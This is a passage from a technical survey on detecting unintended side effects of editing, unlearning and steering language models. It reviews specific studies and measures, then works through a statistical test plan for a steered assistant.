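| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.3 points, so they revealed almost nothing about the side effects. MT-Bench, in which the model writes its answers, revealed more, with scores falling by 0.7 to 1.6 points for the three methods applied to the harmful examples. RMU's MT-Bench score fell by only 0.3, so the gap between standard benchmarks and the search is clearest for that method.

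The 98.7% figure is 74 out of 75 questions, and it doesn't measure how common such failures are. The search kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so nearly all of them were bound to fail again. The adjacent questions are better evidence of how far the damage extends, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Nearly half of those questions failed after RMU, and three quarters after GAKL.

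Some failures may also be part of what the change was meant to remove. For example, the RMU model couldn't coherently answer a question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. This is a side effect only if the aim was to remove dangerous details and not the whole subject. The filter doesn't settle this, because it compared the questions with 200 passages sampled from a larger collection of biology papers. Even so, it removed almost 90% of the adjacent questions for RMU, compared with about 20% for the other methods, so the results for RMU depend heavily on the filter's cutoff.

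### Repairing the holes

One remedy is to train the model on the questions that the search found. Ko and colleagues tried this on the model unlearned with LLMU, using a KL penalty to pull its answers back towards the original model's. Afterwards, none of the known questions got the lowest score, but the repair undid the unlearning: the share of harmful answers to the forget prompts rose from zero to 90%. Ordinary training on the same questions raised that share to only 10%, but left about a tenth of the known latent questions with the lowest score.

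They also added the questions to the retain set, repeated the unlearning on the original model, and searched again. Over three rounds, the harmful answers did not return, but each new search found more questions on which the model failed. On the adjacent questions, the share of lowest scores went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%. These swings suggest that the retain set strongly affects where the damage occurs. Each new search again kept only failures, so the searches don't show that the total damage stayed the same.

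The search has to run separately for every unlearned model, with a judge reading each answer, and it has many settings that may need tuning. If it finds nothing, the model may be undamaged, or the generator may not have produced the questions that would expose the damage. Running the same search on the original model would be a useful check, because some questions will make any model fail.

The reward also determines what kind of damage the search can find. Here, only gibberish earned a 10, so the final set leaves out fluent answers that are false. To find side effects of the Eiffel Tower edit, the generator would need a different reward, such as one for questions where the two models state different facts and the edit doesn't require them to differ. Each question also gets only one answer. A search for damage in conversations could reward the generator for a whole series of messages, but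 each attempt would take more compute.

### Probing around an edit with random noise

*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to existing questions, so nobody has to write new ones or look up their answers. A language model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper's benchmark, EVK-Bench, adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The resulting input corresponds to no actual sentence but lies near the original one. The benchmark makes 6,000 such inputs from 2,000 CounterFact prompts.

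The benchmark feeds each input to the model before and after editing and compares the two internal states at the last token. *Embedding stability* is the cosine similarity of the two states, multiplied by 100, so 100 means they point in the same direction. After 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit, the edits succeeded 99.6% of the time, but embedding stability was only 67.7. In a second test with 5,000 ordinary prompts related to the edited facts, stability was 75.6.

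Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how well editing methods work. The contrast between 99.6 and 67.7 is weak evidence for this, because the first is a success rate and the second a similarity. CounterFact's neighbourhood score, which had already fallen from 78.7% to 70.1%, is a fairer comparison. In two of the three models tested, embedding stability and the neighbourhood score ranked the five existing editing methods in the same order. In the third, LLaMA3, only AlphaEdit's position differed.

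Low stability can also mean that an edit worked. If the noise is weak, the model may still process an altered version of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, in which case the edit is supposed to change the answer. The benchmark has no correct answers to distinguish this intended change from damage. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because the same amount of noise can be slight in one and overwhelming in another, depending on the size of their embeddings.

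There is some evidence that a model's behaviour on the artificial inputs is related to its behaviour on real ones. The researchers added a term to AlphaEdit that keeps the model's next-token distributions on noisy inputs close to the original ones, measured by KL divergence over the most likely tokens. This raised the neighbourhood score on ordinary text by 1.9 to 2.8 points in the three models, but lowered the score for how well the edits carried over to rephrasings by about 1 to 1.5 points. The noisy inputs may therefore be more useful for preventing damage than for measuring it.

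### Predicting the side effects of steering

Before steering a model, a developer could compare the new direction with the directions for behaviours that should stay the same. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. If the direction for conciseness is nearly perpendicular to the one for refusal, it seems reasonable to expect that steering conciseness will not affect refusals.

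Ong and colleagues tested this idea on their matrix. For behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. When those effects have opposite signs, at least one prediction must be wrong. Similarity to the refusal direction also showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusals, so a low similarity isn't evidence that steering is safe.

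Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. It uses between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model, with the judge's ratings. From these, the researchers fit a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$, a set of weights that estimates its rating from the model's activations. They also fit a matrix $W$ that estimates how a change in the layer where steering takes place will appear four or five layers later. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

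$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j \rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the steering direction and the brackets stand for the dot product. A positive result predicts that behaviour $j$ will become stronger. The forecast needs no steered answers, and it also works for behaviours that have no working steering direction of their own.

The table compares the two methods. The first two rows cover the 10% of pairs for which each method predicted the largest effects. The remaining rows give rank correlations between predicted and measured effects for newly steered behaviours, along with an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the matrix.

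| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Direction correct, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Highest possible rank correlation | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Always guessing the more common direction would be right 50% to 58% of the time, so the forecast is informative. But it predicted direction only slightly better than cosine similarity did, and in a matched comparison the difference was not statistically significant in any of the models. The main weakness of cosine similarity is therefore that it ranks the effects poorly. It also can't be used for behaviours without a steering direction, which made up 19% to 28% of the pairs that the forecast picked out.

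The forecast picked out only about a fifth of the effects in the largest tenth, though it predicted the direction of those correctly at least 90% of the time. Some behaviours respond strongly to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by their average response found more of the large effects. Among the top five in that ranking, 42% to 54% were in the largest tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. The ranking requires an existing matrix of measurements, so it can help with the next steering direction but not with the first.

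### Predicting damage from unlearning

For unlearning, distance from the forget set is a better guide to side effects. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, using two models and three methods, and measured how perplexity changed on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic and on passages about the other nine topics.

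The average damage fell with distance in every combination of model and method, but it extended beyond the topic. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent. The last two columns come from a multiple-choice test on the same passages, in which the models were not given the text.

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
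| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage looks worse in perplexity than in answer accuracy. On unrelated topics, perplexity more than doubled, while accuracy fell by about three points. The difference in damage between the same topic and other topics is also much smaller in accuracy than in perplexity. This check covered only one model and method. Measuring perplexity on existing passages is a form of teacher forcing.

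To compare forget sets, Su and colleagues divide the damage elsewhere by the strength of the forgetting:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity ratio on the other passages})}{\ln(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no damage outside the forget set, and 1 means the other passages were damaged as much as the target. The averages in the table give a $\rho$ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Gradient ascent, used here without a retain loss, was by far the most destructive method. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity by at most 65% even on the forget set. They did less damage elsewhere but also produced much weaker forgetting, so the ratio is more informative than the raw change.

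The researchers then trained three standard statistical models to predict $\rho$ before running unlearning, using 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of words and how closely the passages in a set resemble one another. The most useful features compare the forget set with the passages at risk. The strongest was the distance between their average sentence embeddings, with more damage at shorter distances. Unlearning forget sets with very similar passages also tended to do more damage.

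On a topic excluded from the predictors' training data, the best of the three explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the model and the unlearning method. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which predictor would do best. For Qwen after gradient ascent, the simplest predictor explained 75%, and the other two explained 50% and 26%.

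The study's rank correlations are harder to assess because the paper reports two sets that conflict. For UNDIAL, with each topic left out of training in turn, one set gives correlations between 0.86 and 0.90 across both models, while the other gives 0.59 for Llama. The lower set also includes results for a predictor that uses only the average embeddings. The full predictor did better than this one for gradient ascent (0.54 against 0.43) and NPO (0.56 against 0.35), but not for UNDIAL (0.59 against 0.60). Much of the full predictor's performance may therefore come from measuring how similar the two sets of texts are.

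Training the predictor requires damage measurements from many earlier unlearning runs. For one model and one method, the study's 100 runs produced about 1.5 terabytes of saved models. A developer with a single deletion request would do better to unlearn and test directly. A company that receives many requests could use the forecast to decide which topics to test first and which forget sets need more retain data. It is unknown whether the predictor would work on a new base model, because Su and colleagues trained and tested each predictor on a single model and unlearning method.

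## Checking that a measure detects real damage

A test for side effects can miss damage, or it can report damage where a model has only changed its wording. To find out how often either happens, researchers need cases in which they know from another source what the intervention did. They can check a measure in five ways:

- It responds to damage of known size. Researchers harm a model by increasing amounts, for example with random noise, and see whether the score worsens steadily.
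- It agrees with human judgement. This requires readers who agree with each other, which the raters in LEME often didn't.
- It gives the same result on repetition, with other questions, another random seed or another order of edits.
- It predicts loss on separate tasks.
- It finds nothing where nothing changed. A stricter version uses a change that should be harmless, such as the random steering direction in the test of the cross-effect matrix.

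A measure can pass some of these checks and still be useless. The total change in a model's weights, for example, grows steadily with added noise and is the same each time it is measured, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

### Locality scores and the strength of an edit

In a January 2026 study of edit locality, Liu and colleagues tested whether locality scores respond to changes of known size. They first had an unedited Llama-3-8B model answer 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. According to a judge model, only about 33% of the answers matched the reference answers. On CounterFact, the share was 51%. If the unedited model already missed a question, a wrong answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit destroyed knowledge.

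The usual score for ZsRE, token accuracy, hardly reflects this difference. It is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. Token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions the model had answered correctly and 37.6% on the others. A stricter score, which requires every token to match, was 0.5% even on the correctly answered questions, because the model worded its answers differently from the reference answers.

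The main experiment varies how strongly the editing method MEMIT protects other knowledge. MEMIT chooses a weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the layer return the new values $m_i$ for the edited subjects' keys $k_i$. The second, the locality regulariser, penalises changes to the layer's output for keys $k_j$ from other text. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once and varied $\lambda$ over four orders of magnitude.

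They compared accuracy scores with two measures that need no reference answers. The first is the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token distributions right after the prompt, with the unedited model as the first argument. The second is top-k overlap, the share of the unedited model's $k$ most likely next tokens that are still among the $k$ most likely after editing. The table gives the results for Llama, with the neighbourhood score described earlier as the accuracy score for CounterFact.

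| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: neighbourhood score | CounterFact: KL (nats) | CounterFact: top-10 overlap | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: KL (nats) | ZsRE: top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 93.7% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 91.8% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 83.2% | 42.2% | 0.448 | 76.5% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 73.8% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 70.3% |
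| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 71.2% | 43.1% | 0.761 | 66.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 59.7% |

The accuracy scores moved by at most five points, while top-10 overlap fell by 29 points on CounterFact and 40 on ZsRE. KL and top-k overlap also ranked all six settings in the same order as the size of the regulariser term $\|\Delta k_j\|$, a Kendall rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation was also 1.00 in every test with GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B except KL for Qwen on ZsRE, where it was 0.73.

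A score that barely changes can still rank edits correctly. On CounterFact, the neighbourhood score had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 1.00 with the regulariser term in the three models. The ZsRE scores are worse than the published correlations suggest, because the paper omits their signs. For Llama, the paper reports a correlation of 0.60 for token accuracy, but its table shows that accuracy mostly rose as protection weakened, so a tester who relied on it would have preferred the more disruptive edits.

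Token accuracy also failed to detect an extreme case of damage. After editing with RLEdit, the model's most likely next token was the same as before on fewer than 2% of the ZsRE questions, but token accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%.

These results are good evidence against token accuracy but weaker evidence for the new measures. The regulariser term measures how far an edit moves the output of a layer inside the model, and KL and top-k overlap measure how far it moves the next-token distribution. Their agreement shows that larger shifts inside the model produce larger shifts in that distribution, but not that the answers got worse. Any score that changes steadily with $\lambda$ would get the same perfect correlation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the regulariser's strength doesn't determine locality on its own.

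They also acknowledge that reading only the last position of the prompt leaves out much of what happens during generation. Top-k overlap would therefore miss the wrong city at token 40 in the earlier example, just as KL after the prompt does. It also ignores order, so "Paris" could fall from first place to fifth without changing the top-5 overlap.

The study also checks whether each measure ranks editing methods similarly on both sets of questions, as it should if it captures a lasting property of the methods. For Llama, the correlation between the two rankings of ten methods was 0.97 using top-1 overlap, 0.75 using KL and 0.28 using whole-answer accuracy. For GPT-2 XL, the correlations were 0.47, 0.73 and 0.10. KL's correlation varied less between models than top-1 overlap's, and both new measures ranked the methods more consistently across the two sets than accuracy did.

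### Perplexity as an alarm for collapse

Running a set of benchmarks after every edit takes a long time. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring perplexity on ordinary text as a quick way to detect damage. They had found that a single ROME edit naming Elon Musk as the buyer of Twitter left GPT-J unable to write coherent text.

To test whether perplexity detects damage, researchers edited three models to produce versions at 23 levels of perplexity, the highest around 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on tests of language understanding, knowledge and reading. Measuring perplexity on 50 sentences gave almost the same correlations with test scores as using larger sets. With a perplexity of 1,000 as the threshold for collapse, 77 single ROME edits caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2.

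Locality scores did not reliably detect damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and lowered accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of common sense, from 71% to 55%. Another edit had a locality score of zero but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy unchanged.

The correlations provide little evidence about milder damage. Twenty of the 23 levels were spread evenly between the original perplexity and 1,000. Llama 2 started at 37, so its least damaged version probably had more than twice the original perplexity. The paper also reports damage below the threshold. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had a perplexity of about 100, but its accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%.

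Part of the correlation may also come from how the benchmarks are scored. On some multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option whose text the model gives the highest probability, and perplexity is calculated from the same kind of probability. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found correlations between perplexity and accuracy of 0.77 on HellaSwag and 0.75 on PIQA, two such tests that the butterfly study used. On BoolQ, which scores a single token, the correlation was 0.20.

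Later work supports using perplexity to detect total collapse. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) repeated the test on three ROME edits. Perplexity rose 50-fold after an edit that placed China in Antarctica, a type of edit known to cause collapse, and stayed nearly the same after two edits that did not cause collapse.

The evidence is much less favourable for damage short of collapse. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) changed a Qwen model in several ways and measured its perplexity and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The original model had a perplexity of 9.8 and an accuracy of 62.8%.

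| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest random noise | 26.0 | 37.3% |
| 1,000 edits with cautiously tuned LoRA | 29.0 | 62.8% |
| 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit | 30.7 | 27.5% |

LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the existing weights. Perplexity was similar in all three cases, but one model's MMLU score had not dropped and another's was close to chance.

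Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that if a compact model of the usual type predicts some text accurately and confidently, there is another text that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. A very large jump in perplexity is therefore a good reason to reject an edit, but normal perplexity isn't enough to accept one.

### First-token and per-token divergence

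*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found no correlation between first-token KL and capability change across 56 modified models (−0.03, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.24). Teacher-forced per-token divergence had a moderate negative correlation with capability change (−0.48, 95% interval −0.66 to −0.24). However, all the models had been selected to have a first-token KL of at most 0.1.

A measure's correlation with anything else tends to weaken when all models score low on it. Work on quantized models shows that per-token measures have this problem too. Nikolić and colleagues found that their KL values predicted benchmark scores only when the comparison included badly degraded models. They tried 14 variants of their measure, including perplexity, agreement on the most likely token, and KL on answer tokens alone, but none could rank the versions closest to the original.

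The researchers chose the KL limit for this group so that the correlation within it was not significant, which makes the finding partly circular. They therefore repeated the analysis with all versions that kept at least 99% of the original benchmark score. The correlations with KL were −0.07 and −0.23, again not significant. These groups had only 18 and 22 models, so a moderate correlation could still exist.

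KL on individual prompts was no better. For programming problems that only one of two quantized models solved, the researchers predicted that the model with the lower KL on that problem was the one that solved it. Across five pairs of models, this prediction was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Even a thoroughly tested measure may detect only change, not damage. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals to test how well different divergences predict the share of positions at which the most likely token changes. Total variation, averaged over all positions in the text, was close to this share. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29.

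KL almost perfectly ranked copies of the same model on the same text by how many tokens changed. Across different models and texts, however, the copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. This happens because changes in the most likely token grow roughly with the square root of KL. Suppose two texts of 16 tokens both have an average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01. In the second, one token has a KL of 0.16 and the rest have zero. The average square root is 0.1 in the first text and 0.025 in the second, so the first should have about four times as many changed tokens.

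Felicio registered predictions in advance for new text and new models. On program code, the ratio for total variation held for all eight models, but later fell about 10% below one for a new model. The tests cover compression and noise, and Felicio warns that the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

KL divergence and the share of changed tokens don't show whether a change to a model is harmful. In one comparison, two ways of removing weights from a Gemma model produced the same KL, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

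Evidence for one version of KL divergence may not apply to another. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) ranked a model's layers by how much damage compressing them caused. KL gave a ranking similar to that of perplexity when the compressed model came first in the formula, but when the original came first, the two rankings had a weak negative correlation of about −0.14.

Very small values need a separate check. In their PyTorch study, Yang and colleagues found that rounding the logits to a coarser 16-bit format before calculating KL changed the result by 31% to 124% for two 8-bit versions of a Qwen model. A tester should therefore run the whole measurement on two identical copies of a model, and then on the model and a copy with a tiny known change.

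### Tests with better controls

Anand's study includes most of the checks that the usual locality scores lack. It asks whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model weighs evidence about *other* facts. Suppose an edited model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a retrieved document puts it in Rome. The study compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$M = \ln P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{question, document}) - \ln P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{question, document})$$

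A value far from zero means that the model strongly prefers one answer. Some documents are correct updates and others are false, so a good model should be most confident where it is right. Anand sorts the decisions by confidence and averages the error rate as the set grows from only the most confident decisions to all of them.

After 1,000 edits with the cautiously tuned LoRA, this average error rose by 0.107. Random noise of the same size in the same layers raised it by only 0.005, and repeating the measurement without an edit gave no change. Stronger noise raised the error by up to 0.088, so the measure also responds to general damage.

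The measure also correctly predicted the ranking of five edited models on a separate test, in which models answered questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 47% after the LoRA edits and to 45% after MEMIT. The measure was less useful for single facts, and for MEMIT its predictions of which questions would fail were no better than chance.

Repeating the edits in different orders made little difference on Qwen, but on a Mistral model the rise in error varied from 0.047 to 0.149. The study did not compare the scores with human judgement.

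Unlearning researchers have a good method for checking scores, but they have applied it to forgetting rather than side effects. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) trained 30 models on the forget set and 30 without it, then tested how well 12 metrics separated the two groups. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 metrics. Researchers could check a retain-set score similarly by training some models without part of the retain set and testing whether the score separates them from models trained on all of it.

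### Which checks exist

The table lists the checks for the main measures, including those on compressed models. A dash means no published check of that kind turned up. The largest gaps are in human judgement and tests of tool use.

| Measure | Damage of known size | Human judgement | Repetition | Loss on separate tasks | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-based locality | Neighbourhood score ranks edits well; token accuracy can rise with stronger edits | – | Method rankings differ between question sets | Perfect score for one collapsed model | Unedited models score below 100% |
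| First-token KL | Follows edit strength, with one exception | – | Method rankings fairly stable | No correlation among 56 models with low values | Zero in theory; rounding affects small values |
| Top-k overlap | Follows edit strength | – | Stability of method rankings depends on the model | – | 100% by definition |
| Per-token divergence | Rises with added noise; accuracy falls above about 0.01 nats | – | Reliable on one text, less so across texts | Works over a wide range, but not among quantized models close to the original | Zero in theory; rounding affects small values |
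| Perplexity | Rises with strong noise | – | 50 sentences give similar results to larger sets | Detects collapse, but not all milder damage | Nearly unchanged after two ordinary edits |
| Anand's evidence test | Rises with strong noise | – | Stable on Qwen, variable on Mistral | Ranks five models correctly | No change without edits; almost none with matched noise |
| TOFU's model utility | – | – | – | – | – |
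| LEME's article ratings | – | Weak agreement between raters | – | – | – |
| Cross-effect matrix | – | Adequate for 4 of 15 behaviours | Similar results from two halves of the prompts | – | Almost no effect from a random direction |
| Tool-call errors and final database state | – | – | – | – | – |

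## Choosing sample sizes and limits in a worked test plan

Suppose a company has an assistant that researches suppliers, writes reports on them and emails these to colleagues. It has tools to search the web, query a database and send email. Users complain that the reports are too long, so the developer adds a steering vector for conciseness and wants to know whether the vector has changed anything else. All figures about this assistant are invented.

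### Changes and limits

The developer first writes down the intended change, which is to make reports about a third shorter. This implies fewer examples and less background. Names, figures, financial warnings, the choice of tools and email recipients should stay the same. Whether reports must keep minor caveats is debatable, so the developer decides before testing that reports may drop background but not warnings.

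The developer next sets limits, which are the largest side effects it would accept. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) advises researchers to state and justify such limits, which depend on the consequences of the decision. The assistant handles 10,000 tool tasks a month, and the support staff could deal with about 300 more failures, so the limit for tool success is a drop of 3 percentage points. The developer also requires that fewer than 0.1% of runs include an email to someone the user didn't name.

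Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a limit use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is a poor rule for safety tests, because a smaller sampling budget would then justify accepting more harm.

### Controls

The tester gives every prompt to the base model twice, to the steered model once, and to the base model with each of five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

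Differences between the two base runs show how much variation comes from chance. In a pilot with 200 tool tasks, the two base runs differed in outcome on 9% of tasks, and the base and steered models differed on 13%. Most of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without steering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used the same control on 40 model versions. Two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points on 180 questions about self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Scores for the unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so all versions should run on the same server.

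The random vectors show whether damage comes from this particular direction or from any vector of that size. Five are better than one, because a single random vector might be unusually harmless. The decision still depends on the comparison with the base model, since a failed task harms the user equally whatever the cause.

The tests also need to cover the settings users will run the model with. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The model trained on mostly harmful advice gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 30 points less often with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, which was within the noise.

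### Screening with divergence

The tester then measures next-token divergence at every position of 500 reports by the steered model, with the steered model first. Scoring 500 reports by the base model, with the base model first, can reveal content that the steered model no longer writes. The results for the steered model's reports are:

| Divergence (nats) | Base model scored twice | Random vectors | Steering vector |
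|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | below 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 99th percentile | below 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Only the last row clearly separates the steering vector from the random ones. Like the mean, the 99th percentile can miss a change that affects very few tokens. If one token in each 500-token report has a divergence of 2 nats and all others have 0.001, the 99th percentile is still 0.001, but the 99.9th percentile is 2.

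The tester also plots these divergence values by position and reads the text around the largest ones. In this example, many of the largest occur where the model decides whether to send an email, so the tester adds more email tasks. The tester can't use this screen to pass or fail the model, because a large divergence may be a harmless change of wording.

### Paired tool tasks

Suppose the base model completes 80% of tool tasks and the tester wants to detect a fall to 77%. If both models attempt the same tasks, only those on which their outcomes differ reveal which model is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this idea, known as McNemar's test, to compare compressed models with their originals. If the models disagree on 13% of tasks, the number of tasks needed is

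$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.13}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}130$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 3 points. If each model had its own set of tasks, the test would need far more:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940 \text{ per model}$$

With 1,130 pairs, a typical result would be 91 tasks on which only the base model succeeded and 56 on which only the steered model did. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time.

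The 13% comes from a pilot of only 200 tasks, and the true figure could plausibly be 18%. At 18%, the test would need about 1,570 pairs, so it is sensible to plan for more than the minimum.

The amount of disagreement determines the sample size, but it doesn't measure harm. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of a Llama model that disagreed with the original on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions. The first was as accurate as the original, while the second was 0.8 points less accurate.

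They also dropped questions that the original model always or never got right, which cut a benchmark by almost half but kept most of the disagreements. This is risky when testing a steering vector, which may break tasks that the original model never fails.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the tester stops after 500 tasks. The base model alone succeeded on 35 of them, and the steered model alone on 30. The steered model's success rate is therefore 1 percentage point lower, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 2.2. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a fall well beyond the limit.

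An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change is at least as large as the limit, and checks whether the data rule this out. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a 3-point fall and one against a 3-point rise. At the usual 5% level, the model passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. With 500 tasks, the interval runs from −3.7 to +1.7, so the model doesn't pass. If 2,000 tasks gave the same proportions, with 140 and 120 disagreements, the interval would run from −2.3 to +0.3 and the model would pass.

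A difference can also be statistically significant yet acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four of 12 models, all within its limit of 10 points. The largest was 4.8 points, which would have failed a limit of 3.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a sample-size formula for paired equivalence tests that would require about 890 tasks here for 80% power. But it uses the value for a single one-sided test. With 890 tasks, an unchanged model would pass both tests only about 60% of the time. Lakens's formula corrects for this:

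$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.13}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}240$$

Singh's figure is right if the developer cares only about falls and would accept any improvement.

The assistant has to meet every limit to pass. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because an unacceptable change in any measure would still have to get past that measure's own test. But it makes passing harder. With four independent tests at 80% power, an unchanged model would pass all of them only 41% of the time. At 95% power, it would pass 81% of the time. The developer therefore replaces 1.282 with 1.960, which gives these sample sizes:

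| Measure | Largest acceptable change | Assumed variation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks completed | 3 points | Outcomes differ on 13% of tasks | 1,880 |
| Needless calls, in tasks that need no tool | 2 points | Outcomes differ on 4% of tasks | 1,300 |
| Share of false claims in a report | 1.5 points | Standard deviation of 8 points between paired reports | 370 |
| Ten-turn conversations with a contradiction | 4 points | Outcomes differ on 10% of conversations | 810 |

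These numbers hold only if nothing has changed. The developer runs 2,000 tool tasks, so the assistant has an 80% chance of passing that test even if steering really lowers success by 1 point.

### Several samples from one prompt

Running 400 tasks five times each would also give 2,000 results, but they would contain less information than results from 2,000 different tasks. If the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.3 within a task, the variance of the average difference is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The 2,000 pairs then give about as much information as 910 pairs from different tasks.

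*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping of questions by passage.

Repeated samples are still useful when new tasks are scarce. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The tester should average the samples for each task before calculating the interval, or resample whole tasks. The same applies to claims within a report and turns within a conversation.

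### Harms that never appear

The tester checks the log of 3,000 runs with different prompts and finds no email to a person the user didn't name. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $r \approx 0.001$, so the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound here is about 0.15%.

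This result doesn't show that the steering is harmless. If the base model misdirects one email in 10,000, the steered model could do so almost ten times as often and still produce no case in 3,000 runs. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 runs.

The bound also requires independent runs and reliable detection. In the worst case, ten runs on each of 300 prompts provide only as much information as 300 runs, which gives a bound of 1%. If the check catches only half of the wrong emails, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was whenever a study reports no events.

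### Dozens of behaviours

To look for unexpected effects, the developer also has a judge model rate 60 other behaviours. If none of them changed, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce three false alarms on average.

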